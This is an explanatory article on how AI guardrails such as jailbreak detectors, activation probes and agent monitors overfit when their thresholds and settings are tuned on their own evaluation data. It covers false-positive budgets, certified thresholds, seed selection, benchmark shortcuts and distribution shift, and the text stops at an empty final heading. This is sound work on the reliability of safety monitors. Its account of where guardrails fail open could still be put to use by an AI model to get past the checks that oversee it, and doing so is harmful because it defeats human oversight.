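# Overfitting in AI guardrails tuned on their own evaluations

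## What is a tuned guardrail, and how can tuning mislead?

A guardrail is a mechanism that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags those that score too high. Companies put guardrails around chatbots to catch requests for help with crimes, and around software agents to catch instructions that an outsider has planted in an email or a web page. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a guardrail may check each action before the agent carries it out. Nearly every guardrail has settings that somebody must choose. Designers usually tune these settings, which means trying several values on a collection of labelled examples and keeping the value that does best.

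Tuning overfits when the chosen settings work better on the examples used for tuning than on the cases the guardrail handles later. The risk is greatest when the guardrail's published performance is also measured on those examples or similar ones. Worse performance after release does not prove overfitting, though, since the prompts, users or underlying model may have changed.

### From a score to a decision

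A company that runs a chatbot might screen every prompt with a classifier before the chatbot answers. The classifier gives each prompt a score, which is higher for prompts that look more harmful. A question about baking bread might score −0.4, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process 1.9, and a request for help stealing passwords 3.1. The guardrail blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold the company chooses. A threshold of 2 would block only the request about passwords, while a threshold of 1.8 would also block the harmless question about the frozen process.

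Two rates describe what a threshold does. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the guardrail flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the operating point. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a designer accepts more false alarms to catch more harmful cases.

The number of false alarms per catch depends on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 benign prompts and 100 harmful ones a day. With an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%, the guard raises 1,000 false alarms and catches 75 harmful prompts. At an FPR of 5%, it would raise 5,000 false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that production guards run at a small FPR to avoid over-blocking benign traffic.

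Designers often work backwards from such a budget. They collect benign prompts, score them, and put the threshold where only the permitted share lies above it. The cases on which they choose the threshold form the calibration set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this rule for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. With the detector itself held fixed, the rule is

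$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, $C$ is the benign calibration set, $\alpha$ is the budget, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value at or below which a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 calibration prompts, about ten prompts may score above the threshold. The rule doesn't use harmful prompts to set the threshold, and the TPR depends on where the threshold falls.

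The realised false-positive rate is the share of new benign cases that the guardrail flags. It should roughly match the rate the designer aimed for if the new cases come from the same source as the calibration set and the classifier scores them in the same way, but the formula doesn't guarantee a match otherwise.

The usual way to measure a classifier without choosing a threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the same measure in medical testing, also describes it as the average TPR over all possible FPRs. That average includes thresholds at which the guardrail would flag a third or half of all benign prompts,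 and no company would run a chatbot at those thresholds.

### What designers tune, and on what data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a team at Google DeepMind built guardrails against prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Most of these guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The team chose each probe's threshold, the most visible of its settings, by minimising a weighted error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary benign traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks 2. The thresholds therefore depend on the data and on a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters.

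The same team trained each probe design from 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. It compared many probe designs, some found by an automated search, and chose which kinds of conversation to include in the training data. For comparison, it also asked full language models to judge the prompts. A model that answers only "harmful" or "benign" has no threshold to adjust, so Kramár and colleagues tuned the wording of the instruction instead, trying eight alternatives to the original.

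A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the designer of a probe must also choose which layer it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, chose the layer together with the strength of a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, taking the combination with the highest average AUROC on prompts held out of training. They considered eight penalty strengths and every second layer, which gives well over a hundred combinations for a model of ordinary depth. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts overall, so the layer with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at an FPR of 1%. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers also set a cost limit, which is the amount of unsafe behaviour that training allows the agent.

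Data used to make any of these choices can no longer provide an independent test of the guardrail. A guardrail's evaluation environment is the datasets, simulator or tasks on which designers tune or score it. A careful team divides this environment into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for measuring the result. Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one set, and also drew the validation and test data from different distributions. The ordinary benign prompts in their validation set include no coding requests, while those in their test set are all coding requests. They say they did this to avoid optimising thresholds on the distribution later used for testing. Many evaluations of prompt classifiers are less strict, and split each dataset at random into training and test sets.

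### Three causes of a worse result

Suppose the company's classifier did well in evaluation but does worse a month after release. One possible cause is chance in how the company selected it. If the company trained 100 equally good versions from different seeds, their results on a finite validation set would still differ, and the top version would lead only by luck, which would not repeat on new prompts. A single threshold chosen from a single calibration set also carries sampling error, but that error may fall on either side of the target. Picking the best of many candidates tends to make the classifier look better than it is. When designers repeatedly return to one test set and keep whatever scores well on it, the resulting inflation is adaptive overfitting.

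A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals which dataset a case came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the example of benchmarks that take some of their benign cases from Enron emails and some of their harmful cases from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. A classifier can then do very well by learning that text laid out like an Enron email is benign and text in the style of WildJailbreak is malicious. The risk is greatest when a dataset is entirely benign or entirely harmful, because any feature that identifies the dataset then gives away the label. Randomly splitting the cases into training and test sets does not expose the shortcut, because Enron emails appear in both sets and their format predicts the label equally well in each. More data of the same kind would not help either, since the shortcut is perfectly reliable within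 the benchmark.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases met in use and those that served for tuning. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides it into a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between input and label. For the chatbot, the inputs change when students arrive with chemistry homework or when users start to paste in whole documents. The relation changes when the company rewrites its policy, so that a prompt it used to allow now counts as harmful. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) puts the same division into a formula for the change in average loss, where loss is the penalty for errors:

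$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]$$

The subscript 0 stands for the tuning conditions and 1 for the conditions of use, and $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ are the average loss on input $x$ under each. The bracket holds the old relation fixed and changes only which inputs arrive. The last term measures how much the changed relation increases the guardrail's loss on each input that arrives in use. Computing it requires inputs that occur under both conditions, because a kind of prompt that nobody sent before has no old relation to compare with.

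A new version of the underlying model also fits this scheme, though a little awkwardly. Even if users send the same prompts as before, the new model produces different activations, and a probe takes those activations as its input.

Goodhart's law covers two of the three causes, chance in the selection and dataset shortcuts. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. Chance in the selection is the "regressional" mechanism, in which selecting by an imperfect measure also selects noise. Dataset shortcuts come closest to the "extremal" mechanism, in which a relation between measure and goal holds in the region that designers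 observed but fails outside it. The law covers the third cause, distribution shift, only when the guardrail provokes the change, for instance because users reword their prompts to get past it.

### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest test is for the company to return to the same datasets, draw new prompts that played no part in any choice, and score them with the same model and settings. If the result drops by more than sampling error, chance in the selection is probably the cause, because the source has not changed and a shortcut would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) provides the classification behind this reasoning. Overfitting features fail on new data from the same distribution, shortcut features work on such data but fail on data that differ systematically, and the features the designer intended work on both.

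If the fresh sample reproduces the old result, the company has to test on unfamiliar data, because a shortcut does no visible damage until the data change. The other two causes look alike on such data, but the company can separate them by changing the suspected clue while keeping the harm the same. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appears in the same corners. Moving the shapes shows whether the network relies on shape or position. Similarly, the company can rewrite harmful prompts as office emails. A human reader would still call them harmful, so if their scores fall to benign levels, the classifier was relying on the format.

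Developers can run two further checks before release. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the classifier on all but one dataset and tests it on the one left out, though a drop in performance can also mean that the omitted dataset contained a new kind of harm. Fomin also trains a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. If this second classifier succeeds, the guardrail could be using differences between datasets as a shortcut, but the test doesn't show whether it is.

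The evidence for distribution shift is strongest when the result holds on both the fresh sample and the altered prompts, but benign prompts from current traffic score differently from those in the calibration set. If the classifier still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, setting a new threshold from current benign prompts will return the false positive rate to its target without reducing the classifier's ability to detect harm. A new threshold can also correct the false positive rate of a classifier that relies on a shortcut, but the classifier will still misrank the same harmful prompts.

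Sometimes no fresh sample exists, because the makers of a benchmark finished it years ago and nobody can draw from quite the same source again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced this problem with image benchmarks and split the difference between the error on an old test set $S$ and on a new one $S'$ into three terms:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

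$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors over the whole distributions behind the two sets, which nobody can observe directly. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of having tuned on $S$. The second is the distribution gap. The third is sampling error, which is bounded by the size of the new set. With 10,000 cases, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. Recht and colleagues see no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model, but comparing many models may reveal a pattern. If later designs, which have gone through more rounds of tuning, keep improving on the old set but not on the new one, adaptive overfitting is the natural explanation.

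In this formula, shortcuts count toward the distribution gap, because a rule that relies on the email format is correct throughout the old distribution. The designer may therefore still be at fault when the distribution gap is large.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of benign prompts to the chatbot follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. If the scores of harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 3, the guardrail catches 75% of them. The company now uses a frozen threshold, meaning that it keeps the threshold at 2.326 while the scores shift.

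| Scores | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| All rise by 0.5, and the benign standard deviation grows to 1.3 | 8.0% | 88% | 0.966 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The flagged share of benign prompts is the tail of the normal curve beyond $(T-\mu)/\sigma$, where $T$ is the threshold and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. A rise of 0.5 in every score reduces the threshold's distance above the benign mean from 2.326 standard deviations to 1.826, which raises the flagged share to 3.4%. AUROC does not change, because adding the same amount to every score preserves their order. With the wider spread, the distance shrinks to 1.826 divided by 1.3, or about 1.40, and the share rises to 8.0%. The guardrail now flags about 8,000 of the 100,000 benign prompts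 a day, where the company expected 1,000, yet AUROC falls by less than 0.02.

Shire and Kim use the same tail calculation to estimate how much a guardrail's FPR has changed after a model update. They say a guardrail fails closed when its FPR at least doubles and fails open when it drops to half or less. The percentages in the table are only rough estimates, because real scores are never exactly normal and the departures matter most far out in the tail, where a 1% threshold lies.

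The company would probably learn of the rise in scores within days, because users would complain about the new refusals. After the fall in the last row, it would get fewer complaints than before, even though the guardrail would miss 43 of the day's 100 harmful prompts, up from 25.

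## How much of a tuned guardrail's score comes from the tuning itself?

If the source of the prompts and the underlying model stay the same after release, any drop in the guardrail's results comes from chance and from the designers keeping options that scored well by chance. Statisticians can estimate the expected size of that drop, which depends mainly on how many cases the designers had and how many options they compared.

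### Cutoffs in medical tests

Medical researchers studied this problem long before anyone built a guardrail for a chatbot. A blood test or a questionnaire gives each patient a score, and researchers need a cutoff at which a patient counts as a probable case. Many studies try every cutoff on one group of patients, keep the one that best separates the ill from the healthy, and then report the test's accuracy at that cutoff in the same group. The usual criterion is the Youden index, which is the TPR minus the FPR. (Medical papers write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the TPR, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR.)

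At each cutoff, the measured index is the true index plus sampling error, so a search for the highest measured value favours cutoffs where the error happens to be positive. In a small study, a few patients can determine which cutoff is chosen. If a study has ten depressed patients and two of them score 9, lowering the cutoff from 10 to 9 raises the measured TPR by 20 percentage points. The next ten depressed patients may include nobody who scores 9, in which case the same change would not raise the TPR.

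Ewald reported in 2006 that choosing a diagnostic test's cutoff after seeing the data biases estimates of its accuracy (*Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research*). In 2008, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues measured this bias by simulating studies of different sizes (*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*). When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 patients typically reported about 90% for each, and studies with 200 patients about 86%.

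Simulations depend on the score distributions that their designers assume. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used real answers instead. It pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cutoff for that population was 8, with a TPR of 80.4%. The study then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found the best cutoff for each sample, and compared the results with those for the full population.

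| Participants per sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | TPR overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | | 4.9 points |
| 500 | | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

Every sample came from the same population, so the differences between the cutoffs they produced were due to chance. The search found the correct cutoff in only 17% of the samples of 100 participants and in only a third of the samples of 1,000. The measured specificity stayed within one percentage point of the truth on average, because each sample had about nine healthy participants for every depressed one, and most of the bias falls on the rate estimated from fewer cases. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the average bias was close to zero at every sample size. Samples in which the search selected 8 still overstated the TPR on average, because the search is more likely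 to select a cutoff in samples where it happens to perform better than it does in the population.

Clinical researchers often attribute such differences to their patients. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of them the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended the new cutoff for their own population. A guardrail team that finds a different best threshold on each benchmark faces the same temptation to attribute the differences to the data.

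Tuning a cutoff doesn't always inflate its score. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, which compares two mental-health questionnaires, derived cutoffs from three quarters of its data and checked them on the remaining quarter. The true positive rate and specificity were as likely to rise as to fall. Leaving out a quarter of the data hardly changed the cutoffs, so the search had little random variation to overfit.

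To reduce the bias, researchers can fix the cutoff before they see the data, or choose it on one set of patients and measure accuracy on another. With too few patients to split, they can fit a smooth curve to the scores or assume a particular distribution. Leeflang and colleagues found that such methods reduce the bias but perform worse when the assumptions are wrong. Researchers can also correct a significance test for the search for the best cutoff. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene in brain tumours, chose the expression level that best separated patients by survival and obtained a p-value of 0.0041 in one group. After correction for this choice, the p-value was 0.094, which is not significant by the usual standard.

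These remedies are old, but many researchers still don't use them. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, calls the problem "threshold overfitting" and finds that reviewers often rate such studies as having a low risk of bias. When a study states a threshold, reviewers assume that the researchers chose it in advance. Arredondo Montero asks researchers to declare whether they did, justify the choice, validate it on independent data and report performance at every threshold.

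### A threshold with a guarantee

A company that sets its threshold from a false-alarm budget doesn't search for the best-looking result. If the budget is 1%, the company picks the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the calibration set, so that FPR doesn't show how well the guardrail works. The true FPR may be higher or lower, but on average it is close to 1%. The measured TPR is also unbiased if it comes from harmful prompts that the company didn't use to make any choice.

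An average close to the target can still leave a particular company well over budget. The likely error follows from order statistics, the mathematics of ranked samples. Take any benign prompt and let $u$ be the share of all benign prompts, seen and unseen, that score above it. For a randomly drawn prompt, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because one prompt in ten belongs to the top tenth, one in a hundred to the top hundredth, and so on. Now draw $m$ independent benign prompts for calibration and place the threshold at the $r$-th highest score. The guardrail's true FPR, $q$, is the value of $u$ for that prompt, which is the $r$-th smallest of $m$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a known distribution:

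$$q \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; m-r+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{r}{m+1}$$

The chance of exceeding a budget $\alpha$ follows from a simple count. The true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $r$ of the calibration prompts came from the top $\alpha$ of the population, so

$$P(q > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, the natural threshold is the tenth-highest score. Under the Beta distribution, the true FPR then has a 95% probability of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. For the chatbot's 100,000 benign prompts a day, that range means about 500 to 1,700 false alarms.

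A cautious company can choose a threshold that keeps the true FPR within budget with 95% confidence. This is the lowest threshold for which the sum above is at most 5%. With 1,000 prompts, it is the fifth-highest score, which gives an average FPR of 0.5%, so the company gives up half of its budget to guard against an unlucky calibration sample. With more calibration data, it gives up less. The last column below uses the normal scores from the earlier worked example, where a threshold with an FPR of exactly 1% catches 75% of harmful prompts.

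| Benign calibration cases | Certified threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 73% |

Certifying a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 calibration cases. The safest available threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. With $m$ cases, the true FPR at that threshold exceeds $\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. This probability falls to 5% when $m$ reaches $\log 0.05 / \log(1-\alpha)$, which rounds up to 59 cases for a 5% FPR limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

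*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) builds a general method on this result. Neyman-Pearson classification looks for the classifier that misses the fewest harmful cases while keeping its FPR within a fixed limit. The paper's method works with any classifier that produces a score. It divides the benign cases in half, trains the classifier on one half together with the harmful cases, and uses the other half only to choose the threshold by the rule above. Users can repeat the random division several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote.

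Tong and colleagues tested the usual practice on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them benign. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold whose measured FPR was at most 5%, but only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Both methods put the measured rate close to 5% and leave no margin for sampling error, so the true rate is above 5% about as often as below it. With 500 benign cases, though, the true rate typically differs from the target by only about one percentage point, so this error matters little to a company that can tolerate an FPR of 6%.

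A designer can also choose a threshold by weighting each kind of mistake, as Kramár and colleagues did for their probes. Tong and colleagues point out that such weights reflect priorities but put no probabilistic limit on either error rate. A company that worries more about missed attacks than false alarms can instead calibrate on harmful prompts, accepting whatever FPR results. It needs only 59 of these prompts to certify a TPR of at least 95% for attacks of the same kind.

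*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up to this method, notes that the guarantee holds however small the training set is. A badly trained classifier with a certified threshold still keeps false alarms within the set limit, but it catches little harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) likewise notes that its own calibration rule controls false positives without limiting missed harm. That rule uses a more general inequality, which holds at every threshold at once and adds a margin of $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the target, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $m$ is the number of cases. At 95% confidence with 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold set for 1% false alarms guarantees only 5.3%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 74,000 cases. The order-statistic rule is much better when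 the false-alarm limit is low.

Real scores do not always satisfy the assumptions. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 distinct values. Many benign emails share the same score, so moving the threshold slightly either changes nothing or flags a whole block of them. The bound still holds if the guardrail acts only on scores strictly above the threshold, but the true FPR may fall far below the budget, which would also lower the TPR.

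Independent test cases are harder to get. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines probes that monitor software agents, which may try the same task several times. Ten attempts at one task are not ten independent cases, and each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts were independent, about 40% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one in ten attempts. Gao therefore takes the highest score within each task and counts tasks rather than attempts.

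Calibration sets are small when counted this way. In Gao's four test settings they contained 372, 100, 69 and 23 independent benign cases. For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, the first three allowed a threshold at the 12th-highest, 2nd-highest and highest score. The 23 cases in the fourth setting were too few to certify even a 10% budget, which takes 29. The best guarantee they allow is about 12%. Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are too few cases, so the guardrail raises no alarms, and Gao does not report the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

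The same mathematics can help identify a distribution shift. With 100 calibration cases, a monitor certified for a 10% false-alarm budget flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 19%. Gao calculated that sampling error in the threshold and the test together would produce 14 or more false alarms only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases.

All these guarantees assume that the designers fixed the classifier before they looked at the calibration scores. If they certify 100 versions on one calibration set and release the one with the best results, that version's certificate is no longer valid. They can restore it by requiring all 100 certificates to hold at once, which means dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure by 100. The minimum for a 1% budget then rises from 299 benign cases to 757, a modest increase for 100 versions.

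### The best of many versions

No such certificate protects the TPR, where picking a winner does more damage. Suppose 50 versions of a guardrail all catch 60% of harmful prompts in the long run, and the company tests each of them on its own random sample of 500 harmful prompts. The measured rates scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

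The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 50 versions will seem to catch about 65% of harmful prompts, about 5 points more than it really does. This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from 3.4 points for 10 versions to about 7 for 1,000, and shrinks faster as the number of prompts increases. With 5,000 harmful prompts per version, the best of 50 would score only 1.6 points too high.

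Versions of a guardrail are rarely independent in practice, because a team normally tests them all on the same prompts, and versions that differ only in their random seed agree on most of those prompts. If the errors in their measured rates have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's expected advantage over the others from sampling error falls to 2.2 points, from 4.9 if the errors were independent. The shared prompts may still make the whole group look too good or too bad, but selection doesn't cause that error. Part of the winner's lead may also be real, since some versions may be better than others. If true quality varies as much as the sampling error does, about half of the lead should remain on new prompts.

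Tehabsim and colleagues found what looks like an example while testing MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The software comes with a fixed random seed for each of four language models. The researchers repeated the evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, plus the supplied seed if it was outside that range, and ranked the runs by average AUROC. The supplied seed ranked first of 50 for three models and second for the fourth.

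If the seeds had been arbitrary and the four rankings independent, ranks at least this high would occur about one time in three million. It is therefore hard to believe that the seeds were arbitrary, but this doesn't show how the developers chose them. An ordinary search over settings that included the seed would produce the same pattern. Tehabsim and colleagues say they do not infer why these seeds were selected, and they recommend reporting results over many seeds.

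The ranking exaggerates the practical difference in one way and understates it in another. Average AUROC varied rather little between seeds, so first place was worth only a small gain on that measure. For particular kinds of jailbreak the seed mattered enormously. With the seed supplied for the Mistral model, MTK caught every prompt in one family of attacks at a 5% budget, while the median over the 50 seeds was 30% and some seeds caught none. The seed also determines which attack prompts enter the evaluation, so a lucky seed can mean an easier test as well as a better detector. Tehabsim and colleagues separated the two by holding the test prompts fixed and redrawing only the reference prompts, and detection of that family still ranged from 0% to 100%. (MTK also flags too many prompts from real users, for reasons unrelated to the seed.)

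Trying many seeds doesn't inflate the final score if that score is measured on fresh data. Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 seeds for each probe, which made the chosen probe's validation score too high, but they took the final measurement on separate test data.

### Returning to the same test set

Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that builds up when designers keep returning to one test set. In theory, it can be much worse than the inflation from picking the best of a fixed list of classifiers. If a team fixes 1,000 classifiers in advance and tests them on 10,000 cases, standard bounds put every measured accuracy within about 2.3 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If each new classifier can depend on all the earlier results, the worst-case error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of tests to cases, so 1,000 tests on 10,000 cases could produce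 errors of tens of percentage points.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger in *The reusable holdout* using data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. When an analyst used the test set to decide which of thousands of meaningless variables to keep, the resulting classifier scored about 63% accuracy on that same test set.

Their remedy is an algorithm that limits what the analyst learns about the test data. For each classifier, it compares the accuracy on the training set with the accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, it reports only the training figure, and the analyst learns almost nothing new about the test set. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it reports the test figure with random noise added. The test set becomes less reliable only when a classifier overfits the training data, so the analyst can safely ask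 many more questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public competitions. The leaderboard shows an entrant a new score only if the entry beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This hides small accidental gains, so entrants cannot accumulate them. The upper bound on the leaderboard's error grows extremely slowly with the number of entries.

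In 2019, Recht and colleagues found less damage than many expected from years of reusing a few famous test sets. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Because later models kept their gains, Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images rather than to adaptive overfitting.

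*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) supported that reading. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by how often human workers accepted an image's label, and noise in those measurements made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this noise, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

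Kaggle's machine-learning competitions offer a cleaner comparison. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the site computes the final ranking on another part that nobody has seen. The two parts usually come from a random split of one dataset, so there is no difference in distribution to correct for. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The gaps between scores tended to be wider where the visible part was small or the split was not random.

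*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) offers one explanation for why reusing a test set can cause less overfitting than expected. Image classifiers share far more mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer chances for a lucky high score than testing a thousand independent ones. For the same reason, luck inflates the top score less when the versions of a guardrail being compared are correlated.

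More recent evidence shows that selection can still distort a leaderboard when entrants hide their failed attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that can choose to publish only its best result benefits from chance, even if it never changes a model in response to a score. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

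None of these studies measured guardrails, and there are reasons to expect more overfitting in them. Guardrail benchmarks are often much smaller than ImageNet's original test set of 50,000 images. The evaluation of MTK includes families of jailbreaks with only 19, 37 and 44 prompts. If 50 independent versions of a guardrail each had a true TPR of 60%, the best would score about 17 points too high on 44 prompts. A result at a 1% FPR also depends heavily on the few benign cases with the highest scores, perhaps ten in a set of 1,000, whereas every ImageNet image counted equally towards the accuracy. A designer who fixes each of those ten false alarms is tuning the guardrail to ten prompts.

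### One threshold or one for each dataset

Public evaluations of guardrails usually combine several benchmarks, which raises the question of whether each may have its own threshold. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, address it directly. They work for Constellation Network, the company behind the Gate AI detector, and so have a commercial interest in its results. Their evaluation covers attacks on language models in 16 public datasets with 12,111 cases. They criticise rival evaluations for choosing a new threshold on each dataset and for failing to disclose it. Their main results use one threshold for all 16, chosen to give the highest F1 score while keeping the FPR over all the datasets together at or below 1%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.)

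Goehausen and Sousa also report results after adjusting the threshold to match a competitor's published FPR on a particular dataset.

| Dataset | Cases | F1, one threshold for all | F1, threshold chosen for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 662 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| bipia | 125 | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| ilion-bench | 400 | 74.6% | 83.6% |

A company that reported only the last column would make the detector look considerably better on two of the three datasets. Chance explains only part of the difference. Scores on bipia probably follow a different distribution from scores elsewhere, so a threshold that suits them would also help with new cases from the same source. On ilion-bench, the adjusted threshold also allows an FPR of 7.9%, well above the 1% limit for the datasets together. The rest is the bias seen in the medical studies, since Goehausen and Sousa choose each adjusted threshold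 on the same cases they then score. They acknowledge this "double-dipping" and say that it slightly overstates the result. The overstatement may be larger on bipia, which has only 125 cases.

The paper's table shows Gate AI's score with a threshold adjusted for each dataset only where the adjustment raises the score, except in comparisons with a competitor, Lakera Guard. Averaging the adjusted scores would therefore overestimate the usual benefit of choosing a threshold for each dataset.

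The single threshold is much safer, though Goehausen and Sousa describe how they chose it inconsistently. They write in one passage that they searched over predictions for the held-out cases, the same predictions they score, and in another that they used separate validation data. With a single threshold and more than 12,000 cases, which procedure they used should make little difference to the F1 score.

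In a related check, Goehausen and Sousa divided the data into five parts and, for each part, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation cases from the other four, this time without limiting the FPR. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale, while F1 on the held-out parts varied only between 98.5% and 98.7%. The narrow range of F1 suggests that many thresholds do almost equally well on that measure, although Goehausen and Sousa describe the five as tightly clustered. Those thresholds may still differ in how many false alarms they produce. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR over all the datasets was 4.2%, more than four times the limit the company set for its main results.

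In use, a guardrail receives prompts without benchmark labels, so it cannot apply a different threshold for each benchmark. A company can justify separate thresholds only where it can tell the sources apart, for instance if emails and chat messages arrive through different channels. Each channel then needs its own calibration set. To certify a 1% budget in 16 channels at once with 95% confidence, the company would need at least 574 independent benign cases from each channel, or more than 9,000 in all.

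## Which metrics can improve while the guardrail gets worse?

A team that uses a metric to compare seeds, layers or thresholds can end up with a poor guardrail if the metric doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. This can happen even with plenty of data and no distribution shift. Published evaluations often report AUROC, F1 or calibration error, and any of the three can improve while the guardrail becomes less useful.

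### AUROC and the thresholds nobody uses

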